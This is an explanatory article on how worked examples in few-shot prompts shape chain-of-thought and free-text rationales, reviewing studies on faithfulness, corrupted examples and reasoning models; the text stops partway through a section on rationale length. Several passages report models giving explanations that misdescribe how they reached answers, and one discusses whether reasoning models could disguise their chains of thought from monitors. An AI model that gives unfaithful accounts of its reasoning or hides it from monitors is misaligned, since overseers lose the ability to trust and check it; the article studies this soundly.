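# Few-Shot Prompting for Chain-of-Thought and Free-Text Rationales: How Prompt Examples Shape the Explanations Models Produce

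## What a prompt with example explanations is, and what "faithful" and "plausible" mean

In few-shot prompting, the user places a few solved questions before a new question, and the language model answers it in the same manner. When the solved questions include explanations, the model writes an explanation too, and its form, length and content partly follow those in the prompt. Researchers call a free-text explanation of an answer a rationale, whether a person or a model wrote it. A chain of thought is a step-by-step rationale that comes before the answer.

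People read rationales to find out why a system answered as it did. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. In 21.7% of them, the method or a claim about safety depended on treating the written reasoning as an account of what happened inside the model. Such work needs rationales that accurately describe what produced the answer, and a rationale that only sounds right is useless for this purpose and may do harm.

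### How a model continues a text

A language model takes a text and computes how likely each possible next token is, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the end and feeds the longer text back in. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_k$ is the text after $k$ steps, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ means "append". Nothing carries over from one step to the next except the text. They compare the model to a person in a room with a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word between resets.

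A base model, which has been trained on a large body of text, only continues the text it is given. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model (one trained further to follow users' requests), wrote two sentences about Bush and stopped.

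Solved examples can steer even a base model. If a prompt alternates questions and answers and ends with a question, the most likely continuation is an answer in the same format. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, studied this effect on a large scale with OpenAI's GPT-3 and called it in-context learning. The weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, don't change, so the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples (zero-shot prompting), 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The paper leaves open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training, and defines its terms to cover both.

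### One prompt in three forms

Here is a prompt with two worked examples (also called exemplars) and a new question. In the plainest form the examples contain answers only:

```
Question: A train leaves at 9:40 and the trip takes 35 minutes.
Does it arrive before 10:00?
Answer: no

Question: A shelf has room for 30 books. Ana has 12 novels
and 15 cookbooks. Do they all fit?
Answer: yes

Question: An empty tank holds 50 litres. Omar pours in four
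buckets of 12 litres each. Does it overflow?
Answer:
```

With the rationale before the answer, it becomes:

```
Question: A train leaves at 9:40 and the trip takes 35 minutes.
Does it arrive before 10:00?
Explanation: 9:40 plus 35 minutes is 10:15, which is after 10:00.
Answer: no

Question: A shelf has room for 30 books. Ana has 12 novels
and 15 cookbooks. Do they all fit?
Explanation: 12 plus 15 is 27, which is less than 30.
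Answer: yes

Question: An empty tank holds 50 litres. Omar pours in four
buckets of 12 litres each. Does it overflow?
Explanation:
```

And with the rationale after the answer:

```
Question: A train leaves at 9:40 and the trip takes 35 minutes.
Does it arrive before 10:00?
Answer: no
Explanation: 9:40 plus 35 minutes is 10:15, which is after 10:00.
```

Question: A shelf has room for 30 books. Ana has 12 novels
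and 15 cookbooks. Do they all fit?
Answer: yes
Explanation: 12 plus 15 is 27, which is less than 30.

Question: An empty tank holds 50 litres. Omar pours in four
buckets of 12 litres each. Does it overflow?
Answer:
```

A prompt is explain-then-predict if its examples give the rationale before the answer, and predict-then-explain if they give it after. The terms go back to *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018). *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) turned one kind of prompt into the other just by swapping two lines in every example and changing the label at the end of the prompt.

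The underlying process changes more. In explain-then-predict, a continuation such as "4 times 12 is 48, which is less than 50" is already in the text when the model computes its answer, so the model can use the 48. In predict-then-explain, the model writes "no" before it starts the explanation. The order therefore determines whether the rationale could have influenced the answer, whatever effect the order has on accuracy.

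### Where the practice came from

In 2018 Camburu and colleagues built e-SNLI, a dataset of explanations that was first used to train networks and that later researchers drew on for prompt examples. They started from the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which has 570,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or leaves it open ("neutral"). Crowdworkers saw each pair with its label, highlighted the words that mattered, and wrote an explanation using those words. For the pair "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", which is labeled a contradiction, the worker explained that holding a stick means using one's hands. The researchers sent back the 11% of explanations that matched uninformative templates, such as "just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]",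 but still found an error rate of 9.62%. Siegel and colleagues later put 20 e-SNLI items into each of their prompts.

GPT-3 made few-shot prompting popular in 2020, mostly with examples that gave answers without explanations. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a chain of thought between the question and the answer in each example. With eight examples they wrote by hand, the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) mentions one forerunner, the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, which held intermediate computations, mainly for programs. But explanations in earlier work typically came after the answer, and Wei and colleagues chose the phrase "chain of thought" partly to show that theirs came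 first.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got chains of thought without examples by adding "Let's think step by step" after the question. This raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. They needed a second prompt, such as "Therefore, the answer is", to extract the answer in a usable form. Worked examples make that step unnecessary because they show the model where the answer goes. The trigger sentence has since become unnecessary for reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought whatever the prompt.

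### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguished two qualities that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process.

An invented example shows how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Suppose a model sorts product reviews into positive and negative. It labels "The Velmar blender works and does what I need" as negative and explains that the reviewer finds nothing to praise beyond basic function. Changing only the brand name flips the label to positive, and the same happens with hundreds of other reviews. The explanation was plausible but unfaithful, because the label depended on the brand name. "Negative, because the blender is a Velmar" would have been faithful, though most readers would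 have thought it silly.

Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. Human ratings of explanations can only measure plausibility, because raters who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Explanations can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, but none of the highlights would show how the model reached its prediction.

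Checking the logic of an explanation has the same limit. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought in which LaMDA 137B, a Google model, had reached the right answer, and found that all but two were logically and mathematically correct. This is good evidence that the chains were valid solutions, but much weaker evidence that the model got its answers that way. Wei and colleagues called the chain an "interpretable window", but added that a full account of the model's computations remained an open question.

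Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. As Barez and colleagues summarise the finding, the model solved the sum partly through something like a lookup table, with a component for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying, and did not mention the lookup.

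An explanation shorter than the computation will always leave something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg thought a strictly faithful explanation would probably never be found. They wanted researchers to ask how faithful explanations are for a given model, task or type of input, and whether that is enough for the purpose. Despite their scepticism, Barez and colleagues also accept that a chain of thought can be faithful without stating every internal step, provided it states the causally important ones correctly.

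### Two senses of faithfulness

"Reflects the model's reasoning" can still mean two things, which Siegel and colleagues named separately in 2024. A rationale has explanatory faithfulness if it describes what drove the answer, and causal faithfulness if the answer also depends on the rationale's text. Only a rationale that comes before the answer can be causally faithful, but one that comes after can still be an accurate description, as "because the blender is a Velmar" would be.

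*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the causal requirement in terms of paths between the prompt (P), the chain of thought (C) and the answer (A). In the faithful case, the prompt influences the answer through the chain, P → C → A. In the unfaithful case, there is a shortcut, P → A, and the chain may look fine without affecting the answer. An ordinary explain-then-predict prompt leaves the shortcut open because the question is still in the text when the model answers. Camburu and colleagues closed it in 2018 by having one network write the explanation and a second network choose the label from that explanation alone.

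Even when a model cannot bypass its rationale, its answer can depend on the rationale without depending on the reasons in it. In e-SNLI, the wording of an explanation usually reveals the label, and a network that read only the explanation got 96.83% of labels right. For example, the phrasing of "child does not imply daughter" is enough to indicate "neutral".

Levy and colleagues go further, concluding that written reasoning is working state for the model and that people should not read it as an explanation. Suppose a program computes the sixth number in a mathematical sequence and writes down 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 on the way to 42. It needs every one of those numbers, but the list doesn't explain how it got 42, because the rule is missing. The program could even add 10 to each number when writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. The page would then show 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, which would mislead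 anyone who read the numbers literally. Their conclusion seems too strong for text in general, because "4 times 12 is 48" does state its rule, and a model that uses the 48 as 48 has said something true about how it got to the answer. But the argument does establish that causal dependence alone does not prove that a description is accurate. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) similarly concedes that experiments that cut or alter the chain can detect that a model relies on it, but cannot guarantee that the chain contains everything relevant.

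### Why imitation raises the question

The crowdworkers who wrote the e-SNLI explanations were given each sentence pair with its label and asked to justify that label. A prompt that includes such explanations therefore shows the model how a person would defend a correct answer. The examples contain no information about how the model itself reaches its answers. This is also true in the explain-then-predict format, although putting the explanation first makes a justification look like a derivation.

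Models can reach the same answers in other ways. Camburu and colleagues cite a network that saw only the second sentence of each SNLI pair and still labelled 67% correctly by relying on words such as "nobody" and "sleeping", which appear mostly in contradictions. A model that worked this way and had learned to write e-SNLI explanations would give the right label and a sensible reason that played no part in choosing the label. Developers can't simply look up which method a model uses. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that models learn in training as inscrutable to their developers.

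Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, warn that if people and models solve tasks in different ways, a model's imitations of human explanations may reveal little about the model. One of their cases shows what this can look like. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to judge whether a man was outdoors, given a description of him sweeping the ground while someone entered a building. The model assigned 99.8% probability to "neutral" and explained that he might be sweeping indoors. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model assigned 93.8% to "entailment" and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, even though the first description also mentioned the sweeping.

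Imitating the examples can also produce a faithful explanation. In the tank prompt, the model may pick up a procedure from the examples and carry it out in the text it writes, in which case the text describes the process because it is part of the process. This is more likely when the model cannot get the answer without the intermediate steps. When it already leans towards an answer, the rationale contributes less to that answer and is more likely to be decorative, and Barez and colleagues find the gap between text and computation most serious in these cases. Most judgements about pairs of everyday sentences are probably like this, and much of the research on example explanations uses them. Siegel and colleagues warned in 2024 that on such tasks the explanations in the prompt can affect measured faithfulness as much as the choice of model does.

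## Deciding whether to give worked examples, and what models take from them

In 2022, deciding whether to put worked examples in a prompt was easy, because examples with rationales could triple a model's score on math word problems. But researchers didn't know why the examples helped. The model might learn from them how to solve the problems, or it might already have learned this in training and learn from the examples only that it should write out the steps. If the method comes from training, the person writing the prompt has more control over how an explanation looks than over the reasoning in it.

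### What examples taught the models of 2022

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, damaged the examples in various ways and measured the effect on accuracy. They started from the eight math examples of Wei and colleagues, lightly edited, and tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on 800 problems from GSM8K. One example asks how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The table shows the rationale for this problem in each version of the prompt, and the share of GSM8K problems the model solved with that version.

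| Rationales in the examples | Leah's chocolates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | The answer 39 alone | 15.4% |
| Sound | 32 + 42 = 74, then 74 − 35 = 39 | 48.5% |
| Invalid reasoning | 42 − 32 = 10, then 10 + 35 = 45, then 45 − 6 = 39 | 39.5% |
| Shuffled order | They eat 32 + 42 = 74 and have 32 left; Leah originally had 74 − 35 = 39 | 23.1% |
| Irrelevant content | Patricia is growing her hair: 19 + 31 = 50, then 50 − 29 = 21 | 11.0% |

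The invalid rationale works out how many more chocolates the sister has, which the problem doesn't require, and later subtracts a 6 that appears nowhere in the problem. Wang and colleagues rewrote all eight rationales in this way, keeping only the opening restatement of the facts and the correct final answer. The model still solved 39.5% of the problems. The researchers describe this as over 80% of the performance with sound rationales, which is generous, since the model solved 15.4% with no rationales at all. Measured from that baseline, the invalid rationales produced about 73% of the improvement that sound ones did, so sound reasoning in the examples helped, but most of the benefit didn't depend on it.

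The nonsensical rationales were still relevant and coherent. A rationale is relevant if it uses the numbers, people and things in the question and addresses what the question asks. It is coherent if no step relies on a result that appears only later. Destroying either property did far more harm than destroying the logic. Shuffling only the numbers left accuracy at 35.8%, while shuffling only the wording lowered it to 25.8%. Replacing content with irrelevant material did more harm when it affected the numbers (27.5%) than when it affected the wording (32.8%).

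The model's rationales looked the same after invalid examples as after sound ones. With invalid examples, it still reached almost all its correct answers by valid steps, and it made the same kinds of mistakes as with sound ones. It solved 62 problems only with the invalid examples and 134 only with the sound ones. But it did copy disorder and irrelevance from its examples. Of 20 outputs the researchers read after examples with shuffled wording, 14 had incoherent wording. After wholly irrelevant examples, 15 of 20 rationales were also irrelevant, and many turned to stock topics such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses.

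Factual questions gave a similar ranking. For "Who is the grandchild of Dambar Shah?", the sound rationale goes from Dambar Shah to his son and then to that son's child. The invalid one goes from Dambar Shah to the kingdom he ruled, then to the prince who founded it, and then to a child of that prince. text-davinci-002 answered 125 questions of this type, scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with the correct answer. It scored 20.6 without rationales, 45.2 with sound ones, 39.4 with invalid ones and 23.9 with irrelevant ones.

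Flawed examples did less harm to models that had learned more about the task in training. OpenAI's next version, text-davinci-003, scored 54.5% on GSM8K with sound rationales and 51.5% with invalid ones, although shuffled and irrelevant rationales still lowered its score sharply. Google had trained Flan-PaLM on step-by-step solutions to such problems, and it scored 63.8% with sound rationales, 64.4% with invalid ones, 64.5% with irrelevant ones and 21.8% with no rationales. The examples seem to have done little more for Flan-PaLM than prompt it to write some steps before answering.

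Wang and colleagues concluded that the models had acquired most of their reasoning ability in pretraining, and that examples mainly draw it out and specify the form of the output. Eight examples of invalid reasoning could be taken as a request for invalid reasoning, but the models didn't comply. This made the researchers uneasy, because a model that overrides its prompt in this way may also ignore unusual information that it needs. Examples can easily teach a model the topic and order of an explanation, but teaching it a way of reasoning that goes against its training is much harder.

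When the examples contained irrelevant rationales about cats and buses, text-davinci-002's accuracy fell to 11.0%, from 15.4% with no rationale. If the model had worked out its answers without using what it wrote, accuracy should have stayed near 15.4%. So the written steps probably influenced its answers, as causal faithfulness requires. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the irrelevant examples also ended with answers to a different problem (21 for Leah's chocolates), and the model may have imitated that.

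### Numbers, equations and words

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, divided rationales up differently. Symbols are the things that the model reasons about, such as numbers, dates or athletes. Patterns are equations or recurring sentence structures, and text is everything else. The researchers altered one component in every example, left the others alone, and gave the result to Google's PaLM-62B. These are their figures for GSM8K, with an example in which Shawn has five toys and gets two more from each of his parents:

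| Rationales in the examples | Shawn's toys | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | The answer alone | 10.11% |
| Unchanged | He gets 4 more toys; 5 + 4 = 9 | 27.37% |
| Greek letters for numbers | He gets λ more toys; α + λ = π | 25.70% |
| Wrong equations | Errors such as 5 + 3 = 7 | 24.39% |
| Odd word order | "With 5 toys, Shawn started" | 23.22% |
| No equations | He gets 4 more toys | 21.46% |
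| Different people and things | Teddy gets 4 more cookies; 5 + 4 = 9 | 16.60% |
| Equations only | 5 + (2 × 2) = 9 | 10.01% |

Rationales that don't demonstrate addition, such as one in which Shawn ends up with π toys, preserved nearly all of the benefit of full rationales, while correct equations without words preserved none. One test question, which asked how much a crocodile will grow in 13 years if it grows 8 inches in 4, shows why the words matter. With full rationales in the prompt, the model worked out what to calculate by writing that the crocodile grows 2 inches a year, then multiplied by 13 to get 26. After examples with equations only, it wrote 8 × 13 = 104.

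In the Teddy's cookies case, the question in each example was about one set of people and objects, and the rationale was about another. PaLM often copied the mismatch, for instance by writing about sweaters when the question was about apples. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh call such rationales analogical, but a reader would call them wrong, even where the arithmetic was right. So a model can ignore arithmetic errors in its examples and still learn from them to describe something other than the problem.

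Incorrect rationales in the prompt greatly reduced PaLM's accuracy at judging whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. Each rationale named the athlete's sport and the sport that the action belongs to. PaLM got 93.67% right with correct rationales, 71.08% with none, and 46.02%, slightly worse than guessing, when the rationales assigned the actions to the wrong sports. In a math problem the model can recompute a sum, but here the two facts are the whole rationale, and if one is false, the rationale no longer supports the answer given with it. Short justifications of everyday judgements, like those in e-SNLI, are more like these sports rationales than like GSM8K solutions, so the math results are weak evidence that their accuracy doesn't matter.

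Both studies also used tasks on which rationales were known to help a lot, so their results explain where a large benefit came from but don't show how common such benefits are.

### Stronger models and a scoring error

Three years later, in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked whether examples still improved mathematical reasoning. They tested open-weight models including Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and LLaMA3 (1 to 70 billion). Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it. The few-shot prompts also included solved examples.

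The researchers traced the apparent advantage of prompts with examples on GSM8K to the scoring program, which ignored the boxed answer and took the last number in the output instead. In one case the model correctly put 6 in the box and the program recorded 12. This error was more likely without examples, because examples ending in "So the answer is 6" led the model to finish in a form the program could read. The examples therefore raised the score without improving the mathematics. When the researchers made the program read the box, the zero-shot score rose above all the others.

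That comparison was lopsided because they corrected only the zero-shot score. They also used the flawed program to test which parts of an example were helping. They replaced the question in each example with "xxx", then the solution too, and finally the closing phrase, "So the answer is...". Accuracy fell at each stage, but it stayed above the uncorrected zero-shot level until they replaced the closing phrase.

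The main experiments used the corrected scoring for every prompt and compared seven ways of choosing eight examples, from random selection to methods that favour complex or varied problems. The few-shot prompts mostly did no better than the zero-shot prompt. Changing the number of examples occasionally improved GSM8K scores by about 0.2 percentage points, which is well within chance variation. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, zero-shot prompts almost always did better.

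The old examples may have been too simple for these models, so Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 example solutions from two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These examples worked better than the standard ones, and with six Qwen2.5-Max solutions the 72-billion-parameter model scored higher on MATH than it did zero-shot. Most other combinations brought little or no improvement.

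The researchers then corrupted the solutions by replacing half the words with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. In most settings accuracy hardly changed. They concluded that strong models tend to ignore the examples and rely on the instructions. That fits the accuracy figures, but the corrupted prompts still contained the example questions and the instruction to reason step by step, so the model had lost nothing it needed. The researchers also plotted how much weight Qwen2.5-7B gave to different parts of the prompt as it wrote, and found that it gave little to the examples.

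Another of their results counts against the word "ignore". On GSM8K, LLaMA3.1-8B made 183 errors with no examples and 182 with eight. The model always chose its most probable next token, so if the examples had had no effect, the errors should have been the same. Only 91 were. The examples changed the outcome on 183 of the 1,319 problems, correcting 92 errors and introducing 91 new ones. They evidently altered what the model wrote without improving its average accuracy. Such changes matter for a study of explanations even when the overall score is nearly the same.

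Examples improved the reasoning of weak or old models. With corrected scoring, LLaMA3.2-1B, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B gained significantly from them. Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without examples despite being much smaller than the two 7B models, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suspect that developers now train models on so many step-by-step solutions that the models no longer need to see one in the prompt. Flan-PaLM had already behaved this way in 2022.

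They tested only mathematics, but a similar pattern appears in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which deals with generalisations that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Examples raised the accuracy of Llama 2 Chat 7B by 28.74% and of Claude 3 Haiku by 25.08%, but had little effect on most models that already did well. The accuracy of Claude 3 Opus fell by 6.81%.

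### When forty examples share an error

On this evidence, flawed examples look fairly harmless, since older models reason soundly despite them and newer ones barely respond. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a limit to this in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*. They describe the probability that a model writes a particular rationale and answer as the product of two factors: the probability of the rationale given the examples and the new question, and the probability of the answer given the examples, the question and the rationale. Because the examples appear in both factors, they influence which rationale the model writes and can also influence which answer it gives after writing that rationale.

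The team corrupted the rationales and the answers separately. In "false-rationale" prompts, the answers stayed correct but the steps contained a systematic error. For GSM8K, they swapped addition with subtraction and multiplication with division. For questions about dates, they moved the dates in the rationale by 30 days. For Coin Flip, where the model must track whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or don't, they changed "flipped" to "not flipped". In "false-answer" prompts, the rationale stayed correct but the answer was wrong.

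With four or five examples, neither kind of error made much difference, as in 2022. With 40, false rationales halved accuracy on GSM8K and on the date questions. They did little harm on Coin Flip, perhaps because the model could find the right answer from other regularities when the only choices were "yes" and "no". False answers had their sharpest effect on Coin Flip, where the model learned to give the opposite label. Earlier work had suggested that small models can't learn to flip labels, but this one had only 8 billion parameters.

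The flipped labels are an odd case for faithfulness. If the model copied its examples closely, it would track the coin correctly to heads and then answer that it was not heads. The answer would depend on the rationale, but by a rule that the rationale doesn't state. This would be a real case of what Levy and colleagues imagined with their program that disguises its numbers. Accuracy on Coin Flip also stayed stable when the rationales were false. If the model repeated the false steps and still answered correctly, it can't have reached the answer by following those steps as written. The team measured accuracy and token probabilities, so their experiment doesn't settle what happened.

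Examples can be nearly irrelevant in one study and very harmful in another partly because the number of examples differs. Cheng and colleagues used at most eight. Their shuffled words and rows of "XXX" also didn't show the model another method, so it used what it already knew. The nonsense about Leah's chocolates was wrong in a different way in each example, but swapping plus and minus every time is a consistent rule, and 40 examples are a good deal of evidence for it. Cheng and colleagues also used instruction-tuned models and repeated an explicit instruction in their prompts. A few examples usually don't override what a model learned in training, but many consistent ones can. No study here varied the number of examples and the consistency of their errors separately, so we can only guess how much each contributes.

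Training, like prompting, tolerates errors in the examples only up to a point. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions and tested it on four math benchmarks. The model averaged 56.7% before training and 66.3% after training on correct solutions. It still averaged 63.1% after training on solutions with wrong final answers, and 62.0% after training on correct solutions with 70% of their digits randomised. Randomising every digit reduced the average to 2.7%. Shuffling all the steps but leaving the digits intact gave 56.1%, about the same as before training. Training changes a model's weights and prompting does not, but here too the order of the steps mattered more than their correctness until errors were pervasive.

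Yang and colleagues also counted words to see what models pick up from sound examples. They gave base models GSM8K questions preceded by examples from other tasks, such as Coin Flip or the sports judgements. The models still treated the questions as math problems. But compared with "Let's think step by step" and no examples, they used many more connecting words such as "so", "then" and "therefore", and fewer verbs, in keeping with the examples' terser style. Some of these unrelated examples helped accuracy almost as much as math examples did. This resembles the 2022 finding about form, although text-davinci-002 did worse when a rationale didn't fit its own question. The Coin Flip rationales did fit their questions, since both were about coins.

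### What examples do to reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought and then a reply, which may contain a separate explanation for the user. Examples could therefore affect the reasoning, the reply or both.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, advise against giving the model worked examples because few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". They recommend describing the problem and the output format directly instead. Their account of the training suggests a possible reason. They argue that human-written solutions often leave out reflection and checking, which the model learned to do through reinforcement learning on hard problems. Examples might then pull the model back towards shorter, more human solutions.

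That can't be the full explanation. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The researchers chose relevant examples for each problem and wrote them in DeepSeek-R1's style, so they resembled the models' training text. Accuracy still dropped substantially on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

Reasoning models do benefit from examples on other tasks. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 sorted Amazon reviews into five levels from negative to positive. It got 76.77% right with no examples and 91.29% with 30, so "consistently" is too strong. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports gains on unfamiliar algebra tasks for a Gemini 2.0 reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart. The gains levelled off at about 10 examples,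 and performance mostly declined beyond 50.

These tasks probably differ from competition problems in how much of the necessary information they provide. A competition problem contains everything the solver needs, and another solved problem adds only a suggestion about method. But the text of a lukewarm review doesn't determine whether it belongs in the second level or the third. That depends on a convention of the dataset, which a model can't work out by reasoning but can partly learn from 30 labelled reviews.

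OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for models such as o3 and o4-mini and now filed under older products, likewise recommends trying a prompt without examples first. If the output has complex requirements, a few examples of inputs and desired outputs may help, provided they closely match the instructions. The guide also says that asking these models to "think step by step" is unnecessary and sometimes harmful. OpenAI's general guide from 2026, *Prompt engineering*, uses GPT-5.5 and still presents examples as a way to steer a model towards a new task, and it recommends varying them. Its sample prompt has three product reviews, each followed by a one-word label and no rationale.

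### How far a prompt can change a reasoning trace

Examples might still change the form of a reasoning model's thinking, even if they are a poor way to improve it. The best evidence on this comes from tests of instructions. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* paired benchmark questions with rules about how the model should write its reasoning, making over 13,000 tasks. The rules included using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain words and adding a given word to every sentence. Thirteen reasoning models followed the rules between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote in their chain of thought that they were breaking the rule, then kept breaking it.

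*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* tested whether models follow instructions about their reasoning, such as to work through a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such instructions 5% of the time. The models tested followed instructions better in their replies. Larger models did somewhat better at controlling their reasoning, but compliance fell with harder problems, longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning. OpenAI tracked one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through its training on mathematics and found that its compliance fell more than tenfold. Automated prompt search improved compliance with the instructions used in the search, but the gains carried over poorly to new ones.

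The researchers don't yet know why compliance is so low. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (October 2026), a follow-up, investigates this with eight instructions, including ones to leave out a word, avoid the first person and number every sentence.

Examples influence ordinary models far more. Yang and colleagues gave LLaMA3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B examples of long reasoning by other models, and both imitated the reflection and backtracking as well as the length. Accuracy was mostly higher than with short examples. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues, who also found that long examples beat the standard ones, but that giving no examples usually worked just as well.

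OpenAI regards it as good news that reasoning models have trouble changing their chains of thought on request. A model that can't reshape its reasoning when told to will probably also struggle to disguise it from people who monitor it for misbehaviour. But a chain of thought that ignores the user's rule about lowercase letters may still leave out what decided the answer, so resistance to instructions doesn't establish faithfulness. OpenAI itself cautions that a model's limited control over its reasoning is not enough to guarantee that monitoring works.

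These tests didn't use worked examples, which may influence a reasoning trace more than instructions do. Until someone measures this, it is safer to assume that examples of explanations mostly shape the reply. The model can finish its reasoning in the trace, then write a rationale in the reply that copies the form of the examples. The user may then be reading an imitation of the examples, attached to a conclusion that the model reached in different words.

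### When examples are worth including

With a current instruction-tuned or reasoning model, it is sensible to start with a prompt that describes the task clearly and gives no examples. Examples are worth adding only if they improve performance on the task at hand, under a scoring method that doesn't reward their format. The GSM8K case shows how easily an experiment can confuse better performance with a better match to the expected format. If a program reads the output and the format is the only problem, an instruction or a setting may be enough. For instance, OpenAI's interface can restrict a model's output to a fixed data structure.

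Examples are most useful when they show something the model can't work out and the prompt's author can't easily describe, such as the boundary between two labels or an organisation's usual way of writing explanations. They also help base models, and small or old models that don't know the reasoning steps. On unfamiliar tasks, examples may help even a strong model, though ten often help as much as fifty. For reasoning models, input-output pairs are a better first choice than worked rationales, unless the user wants the rationale as part of the output.

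If the examples include rationales, each rationale should address its own question and present its steps in order. One arithmetic error among five examples will probably do no harm on a math task. An error is more dangerous when the rationale consists of one or two facts that decide the answer, or when the same error recurs throughout a long set. Long sets often come from another model, and a model that makes an error once may well repeat it throughout. Yang and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4 to generate their 40 examples per task.

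Leaving examples out doesn't make explanations faithful either, because the model then uses the forms of explanation it learned in training. But adding examples to get tidier explanations can also change the answers. With LLaMA3.1-8B, eight examples changed the result on about one problem in seven, though the total score changed by only one. Comparing the answers to each question with and without the examples reveals these changes.

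## Setting the length and detail of the explanations

A prompt writer can set the length of a model's rationales by writing the example rationales at the desired length or by adding an instruction such as "at most five words per step". Many prompts do both. Here is one question with three rationales that could serve as examples. The word counts include every number and sign.

```
Question: A café has 48 cups. The staff break 6 of them, then buy
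3 boxes of 8 cups. How many cups does the café have now?
```

FULL SENTENCES (26 words)
The café starts with 48 cups and loses 6, which leaves 42. Three
boxes of 8 cups make 24 cups. Adding 24 to 42 gives 66.

WITH RESTATING STEPS (83 words)
The question is how many cups the café has now. We need the number
it starts with, the number it loses and the number it buys. The café
starts with 48 cups and loses 6, which leaves 42. At this point the
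café has 42 cups. Three boxes of 8 cups make 24 cups. So the café has
42 cups and gets 24 more. Adding 24 to 42 gives 66. To check, 66
minus 24 is 42, and 42 plus 6 is 48.

DRAFT (15 words)
48 - 6 = 42; 3 x 8 = 24; 42 + 24 = 66
```

All three reach 66 by the same calculations. The choice between them can affect how often the model answers correctly and how much of the reasoning a reader can check. A longer rationale also takes more computing and more time.

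### When longer examples helped

In 2022 the evidence favoured long examples. *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) used as its examples the eight GSM8K training problems whose solutions had the most steps, counting each line as a step. These solutions averaged 9.0 steps, compared with 3.4 for the hand-written examples of Wei and colleagues and 2.8 for randomly chosen ones. Text-davinci-002 solved 55.4% of the GSM8K test problems with the long examples, 48.1% with the hand-written ones and 49.7% with the random ones. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 also wrote more steps after seeing longer examples.

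The researchers applied the same idea to the model's output. They sampled 50 solutions per problem and took the most common answer among those with the most steps. With this method, text-davinci-002 scored 72.6%, only slightly higher than the 71.5% it scored when they took the most common answer among all 50.

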